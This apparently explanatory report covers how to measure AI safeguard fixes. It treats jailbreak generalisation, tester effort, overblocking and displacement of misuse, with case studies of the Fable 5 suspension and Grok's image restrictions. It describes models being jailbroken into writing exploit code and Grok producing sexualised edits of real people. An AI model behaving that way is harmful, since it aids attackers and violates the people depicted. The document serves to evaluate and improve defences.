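*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of how defenders find and repair weaknesses, uses the term "patch region" for a family of attacks that a single repair can stop. Suppose 1,000 wordings get past a filter, and testers look for them by trying one of the 1,000 at random each time. When k of N wordings are still open, an attempt finds one with probability k/N, so the next discovery takes N/k attempts on average. Adding up these waits gives the expected number of attempts needed to find everything:

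N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

If each fix blocks only one wording, the testers need about 7,500 attempts. If the wordings fall into ten equal families and each fix blocks a whole family, N is effectively 10 and the testers need about 29 attempts.

The study assumes that testers have some chance of finding a working attack in every open family. If a weakness appears only in Swahili and none of the testers speaks Swahili, they could make any number of attempts without finding the weakness.

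### Five sets of requests

Testers can find out how broadly a fix applies by sending the old and new versions of the system five sets of requests, each less similar to the original report than the last. The results below are invented.

| Requests | Success before the fix | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats of the reported request | 90% | 0% |
| Paraphrases | 85% | 4% |
| Other languages and formats | 80% | 30% |
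| Held-out variants, which the developer did not use to build the fix | 75% | 25% |
| Fresh attempts by testers who know about the fix | 70% | 35% |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had fully blocked the reported request, even though informed testers still succeed half as often as before. Testers need to try even the exact request many times, because a model may refuse it once and answer it the next time. Some systems fail this test with exact repeats. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

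The held-out set should contain kinds of variation that the developer left out of training entirely. If the developer generates 1,000 paraphrases, trains on 800 and tests on the other 200, the test items will closely resemble the training items and the result will overstate how well the fix covers rewordings.

Testers should also send the harmful requests without any attempt at a bypass. In October 2025, MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, proposed reporting a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's results on plain requests and its results under known attacks. Testers should report both scores with the gap, because the gap can narrow when a system becomes less safe. For example, if failures on plain requests rise from 2% to 10% while failures under attack stay at 30%, the gap narrows from 28 points to 20.

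Some developers regularly retrain their filters on the jailbreaks they find. Clymer and colleagues point out that this retraining has few chances to work during an ordinary safeguard test, because testers seldom find a jailbreak and the retraining may run only once a day. They suggest evaluating the retraining separately, on a set of cases that deliberately over-represents those where testers found a jailbreak.

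### How well fixes generalise

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave several defences one example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy for the defences to learn from. The best defence, a retrained input filter, cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and of unseen variants by 93.6%. Of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that used to succeed, about 4 using the same strategies and 64 unseen variants would still get through, so a developer that tested only the same strategies would miss most of the remaining risk.

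Text-matching rules cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained filter did. Generating more artificial examples helped the retrained filter considerably. The researchers chose the variants in advance, so the experiment did not test attackers who study the new filter and adapt to it.

Results from 2025 were less favourable on entirely new kinds of attack. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compared a detector that researchers kept retraining on past attacks with an "active monitor", which isolates the suspicious part of a message and checks whether it makes a model answer other harmful requests. On 2,800 prompts from two automated attack methods that neither had seen, the active monitor caught four times as many attacks as the retrained detector, and five times as many of the attacks that produced harmful answers.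 It still missed some, particularly when part of the message was nonsensical.

These findings are compatible, because a variant of a known strategy resembles the training examples more than a new strategy does. A developer's good results on variants are therefore much stronger evidence about that family of attacks than about a new one.

### Counting testers' effort

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attacker made. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. For chemical-weapons requests, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance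 against Neon. In practice, the chances could be lower because similar attempts tend to fail together, or higher because a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported several comparisons from this work:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
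|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Current models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The institute had broken every system it tested. Davies attributed the longer times mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. He called time a "pretty rough metric". In the first row, for example, the institute broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent inventing the attack.

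Testers' tools also improve. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reports that the institute developed a stronger automated method in February 2026 and found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. A few months earlier, testers had spent over 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defence without finding one. The two results come from different systems and testers, so they do not show that safeguards got worse. A developer that tested its old filter in January and its new one in April could wrongly conclude that the fix had failed because the testers had better tools the second time. It should test both versions at the same time, with the same tools and comparable teams.

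FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) measured effort in money. It estimated what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI held back some attacks. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

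Results should include teams that fail to break the system, just as repair times should include unresolved incidents. Suppose five teams break the old version after 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 hours. Of five comparable teams that try the new version, three break it after 3, 7 and 9 hours, and two give up after 20. The median time rises from 2 hours to 9. Leaving out the two unsuccessful teams would lower the new version's median to 7 and understate the improvement.

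### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the next three weeks.

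| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | After learning of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, the US government bars foreign nationals from using either model; Anthropic cannot check nationality in real time, so it suspends both for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
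| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a retrained classifier |

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block this behaviour and send the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" more than 99% of the time. The model may still occasionally give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

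The 99% therefore describes one technique and one classifier. It is not the share of all jailbreaks, or of all harmful hacking requests, that Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic's announcement leaves several questions open:

- **The number of attempts.** Even if none got through, Anthropic would need about 300 independent attempts to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.
- **The variety of the attempts.** They could be near-copies of Amazon's prompts or broad variations on them, and they may or may not resemble the classifier's training examples.
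- **The starting point.** Anthropic does not give the old classifier's block rate for the same attempts.
- **Adaptation.** The figure doesn't show how long someone who knew about the new classifier would need to find another route.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement carries some weight because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But the public learned of it from Anthropic, without figures. It also covers both versions, and if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is little help in estimating how much the new classifier added.

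Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This makes the 99% figure harder to interpret, because a developer can make any filter block more attacks by lowering its threshold for flagging requests. Peng and colleagues controlled for this by adjusting their retrained filter's threshold until it refused as many requests as the original system, then comparing how often attacks succeeded. Anthropic published no such comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether its classifier got better at recognising the technique or simply flags more requests overall.

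After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks, which brings in new attempts by people who know about the fix. It is a poor measure of effort, though, because researchers seldom report the hours they spent on failed attempts.

### How serious the original bypass was

A developer can't judge the benefit of closing a jailbreak without knowing how much harm it made possible, and the government and Anthropic disagreed sharply about that. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official accused the company of not taking requests to fix the problem seriously. It also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never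 refused to fix anything and that officials had given no details in their first call.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the suspension, called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

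Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Katie Moussouris, who read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her and considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Dozens of experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls.

Anthropic's comparison is the best published evidence on the question because it measures what an attacker gained over other available tools. However, it covered simple, known vulnerabilities that many models can easily find, so it cannot show whether the same technique would also have worked on difficult ones that only Mythos 5 can find. Testers could settle this by trying the technique on those harder vulnerabilities. The government's broader claim would imply that it worked on them, but the officials who made the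 claim were unnamed and published no evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review before the order and that the law required none.

### A scale for severity

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things and add up the scores:

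- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, no quick fix exists. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, the capability gain would be zero or close to it. The scale gives most weight to the comparison on which Anthropic had based its defence, which is sensible but also convenient for Anthropic.

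The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall to zero even if no one fixes the jailbreak. A developer that reports fewer severe open jailbreaks should say how many it fixed and how many were only downgraded.

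CNAS proposed a different set of criteria in June. One criterion missing from Anthropic's list is depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating, modelled on the CVSS scale for software flaws. It covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

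### Counting the legitimate requests a fix blocks

The standard measure of overblocking is the false positive rate:

false positive rate = legitimate requests blocked / all legitimate requests

Small changes in the false positive rate can affect many people. If a service receives 10 million legitimate requests a day, a fix that raises the rate from 0.3% to 0.8% would wrongly flag 50,000 more of them each day.

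| | Before the fix | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 0.8% | +0.5 percentage points |
| Legitimate requests blocked per day | 30,000 | 80,000 | +50,000 |

The average rate of wrongly blocked requests can be low even when the rate for one subject is high. If 200,000 of the daily requests concern computer security, and all the extra blocks fall on those, the fix stops a quarter of legitimate security requests. The developer should therefore report the rate for the affected subject as well as for all traffic.

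The overblocking rate has to be measured on ordinary traffic, because it will be far higher on a challenge set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Overblocking is much easier to measure than rare harm. About 3,400 legitimate requests from each period are enough to detect a rise from 0.3% to 0.8%, by the sample-size formula used earlier for failure rates. To save work, reviewers can read a random sample of blocked requests and multiply the share that were legitimate by the total number of blocks, which estimates how many legitimate requests were blocked.

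At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's system switched to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a session contains 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a switch, that is less than about 0.26% of requests. CSO, a security publication, reported that the system switched models during routine incident-response work by Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. A switch disrupts the user's work less than a refusal, because the weaker model still answers, so developers should count the two separately.

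Anthropic has since loosened some of these safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own testing. The following month, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Some of the earlier interventions were presumably justified, so neither percentage measures the fall in the false positive rate.

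Blocking fewer requests is an improvement only if the filter still stops the harmful ones. In December 2026, the company Artificial Analysis launched an index that scores both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). A combined score helps buyers compare models, but it can stay level while one component improves and the other gets worse. A developer that loosens a filter should publish both components and rerun the tests for every jailbreak it had fixed. Anthropic's 99% figure, for instance, applies to the classifier it announced on June 30, and a looser successor would need a new measurement.

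## Tracking misuse that moves to other services

A fix can block every rewording of a harmful request and still leave total harm unchanged if the people it stops continue on other services. Criminologists call this displacement. Testers can look for reworded requests within the product, but other kinds of displacement, such as a move to another service, are harder for the developer to see.

| Where the misuse goes | What the developer can see |
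|---|---|
| Another account on the same service | The harmful conversations, but not that the same person is behind them unless it can link the accounts |
| Another model or product from the same company, as when people turned from Grok on X to Grok's own app | Everything, if its monitoring covers all its products |
| A competitor's model | Nothing, unless the competitor shares information |
| An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run | Nothing |
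| A website where people share or request the results | Public posts, but usually not which tool made them |

Suppose a developer bans 1,000 people who each make ten harmful images a week. Of these, 400 stop, 100 return under new names and 500 move to a competitor. The developer measures a fall from 10,000 images a week to 1,000, or 90%, but the total across both services falls by only 40%. If the competitor's weaker safeguards let the 500 make twenty images a week each, the total instead rises by 10%.

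A fix in one place can also reduce misuse nearby, the opposite of displacement, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes two ways this can occur. Offenders may be unsure how far the extra risk extends, or they may decide that the reward no longer justifies the effort. Someone banned from a chatbot might likewise assume that the company's image generator has banned them too. A developer's own figures for one product would show neither this benefit nor displacement.

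### A quotient for displacement

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, presented a way to measure both effects, the weighted displacement quotient:

quotient = (change in B/C) / (change in A/C)

A is the number of incidents where the intervention takes place, B is the number where offenders may go instead, and C is the number in a control area that neither the intervention nor the displaced offenders affect. Dividing by C removes changes that happen everywhere. For an AI system, A could count incidents on one image generator, B on a competing one, and C on a similar service in a market that the first generator's users cannot easily switch to.

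| | Before | After | Before, divided by C | After, divided by C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| B | 200 | 380 | 0.10 | 0.19 | +0.09 |
| C | 2,000 | 2,000 | | | |

The quotient is 0.09 / −0.30 = −0.3, so 30% of the fall in A reappeared in B. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, part of a guide for American police, also gives a total net effect, the number of incidents prevented in A and B together:

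net effect = [A before × (C after / C before) − A after] + [B before × (C after / C before) − B after]

The net effect here is 600 − 180 = 420. This result depends heavily on the control, C. If C had fallen from 2,000 to 1,600, A and B should also have fallen by a fifth without any fix. The same counts for A and B would then give a quotient of −0.55 and a net effect of only 180.

The centre's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* explains how to read the quotient.

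| Quotient | Meaning, if A fell relative to C |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | B improved by more than A did |
| Between 0 and 1 | B improved too, but by less |
| 0 | No change in B |
| Between −1 and 0 | Some misuse moved to B, but the fix still did more good than harm |
| Below −1 | B gained more misuse than A lost |

These readings are valid only if the fix worked in A. If A rose from 1,000 to 1,100 and B from 200 to 250 while C stayed the same, the quotient would be +0.5, which would suggest that the benefit spread to B even though both places got worse. An analyst should therefore check the change in A/C first.

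The quotient also has no margin of error. Wheeler told a colleague that confidence intervals couldn't be calculated for it, and he proposed a different statistic in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (2018). It adds the changes in A and B and subtracts the changes in the control areas. In the example, that gives a fall of 420 incidents. If every incident is independent, the standard error is the square root of the sum of all six counts, or about 77, so the 95% interval runs from about 270 to 570 incidents prevented. The real interval would be wider if a few prolific users caused many of the incidents.

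The centre says that its formulas work for any form of displacement if B is somewhere offenders would plausibly go, the areas are of comparable scale, and C is free of contamination. Keeping C uncontaminated is hard online. If some of the misuse from A moves into C, A's fall looks larger than it was and B's rise looks smaller. The calculation also omits misuse that moves somewhere nobody counts it, such as an open-weight model on a private computer.

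The comparison also depends on whether A and B count attempts or harmful outputs. If they count attempts, and the model in A refuses half of them while the model in B refuses none, the 180 displaced attempts produce 180 harmful outputs in B, when they would have produced 90 in A.

### How often crime moves around the corner

Reviews of policing studies suggest that displacement is seldom complete, so closing one route may still be worthwhile. Bowers and colleagues combined 16 studies of police operations in small areas, such as extra patrols where crime was concentrated. Crime fell significantly in the target areas. It also tended to fall in the surrounding areas, but that change was not significant.

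The earlier reviews they summarise had similar findings. One from 1993 found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies. Another, from 2009, covered 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and surveillance cameras. It found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Only 13 of those evaluations had enough data to estimate how much crime had moved, and in those, less crime tended to move than was prevented.

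*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies with 40 usable tests of displacement. Crime in the surrounding area tended to fall in 29 tests and to rise in 11. Only one of the rises was statistically significant, in an experiment with foot patrols in Philadelphia, and even those patrols prevented more violent crime than they displaced. The main counterexample is a large experiment in Bogotá, where intensive policing seemed to push more property crime into nearby streets than it prevented.

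Most of these tests looked only at the streets next to the target area. Braga and colleagues quote an older warning by the criminologists Barr and Pease that, if all the crime were displaced, some of it would move to areas or offences outside the study, or spread too thinly to distinguish from ordinary variation. The studies are therefore better evidence that crime rarely moves to adjacent streets than that it rarely moves at all.

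The results may also not carry over to AI, because a chatbot user can switch services more easily than a burglar can learn a new district. Bowers and colleagues explain that, if offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, they are less likely to move when the alternative is harder or riskier. By that reasoning, displacement should be common for misuse that many models can handle, such as writing phishing messages, and rarer for misuse that needs the most capable models. It should also become more common as open-weight models improve, so a developer can't assume that an old estimate still applies.

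### Deepfake forums after MrDeepfakes closed

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) studies displacement in one kind of AI misuse, fake sexual images of real people. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, shut down after a service provider stopped serving it. The study treats the vote and the shutdown as a single event and examines what happened on three other forums.

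The researchers named only 4chan, an anonymous message board, because naming the other two sites could send visitors there. Website A has a section for deepfakes with strict posting rules. On Website B, users choose their own tags, such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". On 4chan, the researchers counted posts on a board where users ask others to find or make sexual images. They read 1,000 opening posts and classified 86.1% as requests for fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

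The data covered 48 weeks, about half of them after the House vote. For each deepfake category, the researchers built a synthetic control from other pornographic categories on the same site and measured the gap between the category and its control.

They then ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each suitable comparison category as if the event had affected that one instead. For every category, they divided the prediction error after the event by the error before it. On Website A, the deepfake section had the highest ratio among the 27 categories, so its p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

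| Forum and category | Measure | Average weekly gap | Placebo p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
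| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

None of the three forums had a lasting fall in activity. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded that the event had mainly moved activity between platforms instead of suppressing it. There is strong evidence that activity did not collapse, but weaker evidence that it moved.

The two events came a week apart, so the study cannot separate their effects. The law may have deterred some people while the closure sent others to new sites, in which case the total would hide both effects. The data end in September 2025, about four months after the law took effect, so they can't show how people respond to sustained enforcement.

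On Website A, activity began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, more than a month before the House vote. The researchers reran the analysis with a start date of March 16, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap in posts was similar, at 763 a week, but the ratio of prediction errors rose from 79 to 635. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. Another possibility is that AI tools were improving and deepfakes were already growing faster than other pornography. A control made of older genres could not reproduce that growth.

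Website B's results depend on how users tag their posts. "AI-generated" gained about 103 posts a week while "Celebrities" lost 65, although the loss was not significant. Some users may just have stopped using the "Celebrities" tag, which drew attention to a real victim. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge this possibility and warn against adding the counts for different tags together, because one post can have several. The "AI-generated" tag was also fairly new and may include pictures of people who do not exist.

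On 4chan, only ten categories were left for the placebo test, so no result could have a p-value below 0.10 or meet the usual 5% standard. The researchers marked the increase as significant because its p-value was 0.10, the lowest possible. The site had also been offline from April 14 to April 25 and was still recovering when the House voted.

A rough calculation suggests that users moving from MrDeepfakes cannot explain most of the increase. According to the study, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, an average of about 130 a week. Website A alone gained 737 a week. Unless MrDeepfakes was far busier in its last months, or its posts are not comparable, most of the extra posts must have come from new activity or from elsewhere. The study could not check this because it did not follow individual users from one site to another.

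MrDeepfakes itself had launched a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community.

### When a platform bans a whole community

Studies of social platforms can sometimes follow people who move to another service, because many keep their usernames. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) tracked two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntary celibates. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Both communities set up their own websites.

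The researchers compared 120 days on Reddit with 120 days on the new sites. Daily posts fell by an estimated 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. The average number of posts per user rose, but the people who moved had already been unusually active on Reddit, so the rise doesn't show that the ban energised them. Among users with the same name on both sites, a typical member posted about 43% less after moving from The_Donald and 31% less after moving from Incels.

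The most active quarter of these users cut their posting by about 75%, while the least active quarter posted at least twice as much as before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found the drop among the most dedicated members reassuring. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even without a ban.

Among The_Donald posts that mentioned favourite targets such as Democrats and leftists, the share that a classifier scored as highly toxic rose by 42% after the move. The share did not change significantly among Incels. If the 42% rise applied to all The_Donald posts, the total number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 36%, because the community posted so much less. The remaining toxic posts may have been more dangerous, but counting posts doesn't measure that.

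Other studies found both reductions and migration. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that banned influencers received less attention across the internet, not just on the platform that banned them. It also cites evidence that when Amazon cut off Parler, a lightly moderated social network, Parler's users did not reduce their overall use of such fringe platforms. *The Great Ban* (2024) describes a study of Twitter bans in which supporters of the banned influencers generally became less active and less toxic, but a minority became much more active and toxic.

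*No Easy Way Out* (2023) lists many cases of migration. After Reddit banned r/Incels, for example, two independent forums appeared and grew rapidly. Their growth is compatible with the 73% drop, because a forum can grow quickly from a small base, and 120 days is too short to show how large it will become. A developer that checks for displacement only once, a month after a ban, could similarly miss a slow recovery in misuse.

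Migration also affects the services that users move to. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) followed two banned Reddit communities to Voat, a similar site with looser rules, and found that language there was generally much more toxic. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) found that toxicity doubled in Voat's general-interest communities, although in most months fewer than 5% of newcomers became central members.

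*Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) found that people who used both fringe sites and Reddit brought antisocial behaviour back to Reddit, and that the effect grew with their time and activity on the fringe sites. The early benefit of a developer's ban may therefore shrink if misusers learn new methods elsewhere and try them on the original service.

Whether a smaller but more extreme group is an improvement depends on the harm. Losing the least determined 70% removes most of the spam but may hardly reduce the danger of a biological weapon.

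### Banned actors in developers' threat reports

AI developers' reports on the people they ban contain some direct evidence of displacement. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and increasingly found actors who seemed to use several AI models. The cases include most of the routes in the table at the start of this section.

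- **Return to the same service.** "Stop News", an influence operation probably from Russia, came back to ChatGPT. It used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other models.
- **Several accounts.** One Russian-speaking malware developer used a handful of ChatGPT accounts to work on the same code.
- **A competitor.** OpenAI had disrupted an operation it called "A2Z" in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same actor.
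- **An open-weight model.** Chinese-speaking users who wrote phishing messages with ChatGPT also asked it how they could automate more of the work with DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead.

OpenAI found the link to Anthropic's case only because Anthropic had published enough detail. OpenAI also passes technical details about some banned networks to industry partners, which could help other companies block those networks.

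OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described operators running AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own computers.

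A test of the model would have counted the refusal as a success, and within ChatGPT it was one. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user came back with the paperwork. Most users don't disclose what they do after a model refuses them.

Such cases show that displacement happens, but not how often. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it can count a returning actor only if it recognises them. Suppose a developer bans 100 operations and later identifies 10 that have returned. If it recognises half of those that return, 20 have returned, and if it recognises one in six, 60 have. The other operations may have stopped or moved to a competitor, and if they leave no trace, the developer cannot tell which.

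The content of the reports is also uncertain. In the 2026 report, OpenAI's main evidence about two scam networks was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those messages suggested that one network was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and earning thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

To show displacement, a developer needs evidence that an operation's use of another service increased because of a ban. Evidence that the operation used several models isn't enough, because it may have used ChatGPT and a competitor's model side by side from the beginning. Even in the A2Z case, the order of the two discoveries doesn't prove that the ban caused the move.

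Two companies could estimate how often bans lead operations to move to another service by following a fixed group of banned operations. Suppose that 30 of 200 operations were already using the second company's model before the first company banned them, and that 70 were using it three months later. In a comparison group of 200 similar operations that the first company had not yet detected, the number rose from 30 to 40 over the same period. The ban would then account for about 30 of the 40 additional operations, or 15% of the group.

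The companies could build the comparison group afterwards from operations the first company caught later, so nobody would have to delay a ban. They would need to agree on what counts as the same operation and find a lawful way to match accounts. The estimate would still leave out companies that did not take part and anyone who had switched to an open-weight model on their own computer.

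## Grok's image restrictions: what several outside measurements of one fix showed

Outsiders can rarely count a chatbot's harmful outputs, because most conversations are private. Grok is an exception because its developer, xAI, built it into the social network X, where anyone can tag the Grok account in a post and get a public reply. In the winter of 2025–26, many people used it to edit photographs of other people so that they appeared undressed. X restricted the feature twice within a week, and several outside groups measured what Grok produced before or after. None had the company's internal data, and no two used the same definition of a harmful output.

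### Two restrictions in one week

xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website since August 2025, according to a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European nonprofit. Image generation and editing reached all Grok users in December, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports from a Virginia lawsuit. Requests to undress people grew during the month. They exploded on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

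*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), used an analytics company's data to count the images that Grok posted on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. In the next nine days, from December 31 to January 8, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

On January 8 or 9, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. On January 14 or 15, it announced that the account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Sources differ by a day on both dates, probably because of time zones. X described the ban as already in place, so it may have started before the announcement.

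### Five sets of figures

AI Forensics, The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate measured the images at their peak. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot themselves, as the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes. The longest study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, came later. In it, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), all of Delft University of Technology, examined public conversations from after both restrictions.

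| Measured by | Dates | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | 20,000 images on X | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| AI Forensics | Jan 13–14 | Size not given | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1–7 | 525,000 images on X | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | 20,000 random images on X | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in suggestive fluid | About 65% |
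| Reuters | Jan 14–16 | 55 prompts | Sexualised images of the reporters | 45 (82%) |
| Reuters | Jan 27–28 | 43 prompts | Sexualised images of the reporters | 29 (67%) |
| Fontana and colleagues | Feb 19 – Mar 27 | 50,041 public conversations in which Grok made an image | The user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person, and Grok made it | 1,526 (3%) |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't show that abuse fell from 65% to 3%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate would count a picture of an invented character in a swimsuit, but the Delft researchers would not. The Delft researchers would count a picture of a fully dressed real person whom Grok had moved into a sexual pose, but AI Forensics would not. The Reuters figures are success rates for deliberately harmful prompts, so they don't measure how common such prompts were.

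Fontana and colleagues published their grader's instructions, and AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests along with its December images. Applying those instructions to the older AI Forensics collection would produce the missing baseline under a common definition.

### How much of the peak was sexualised

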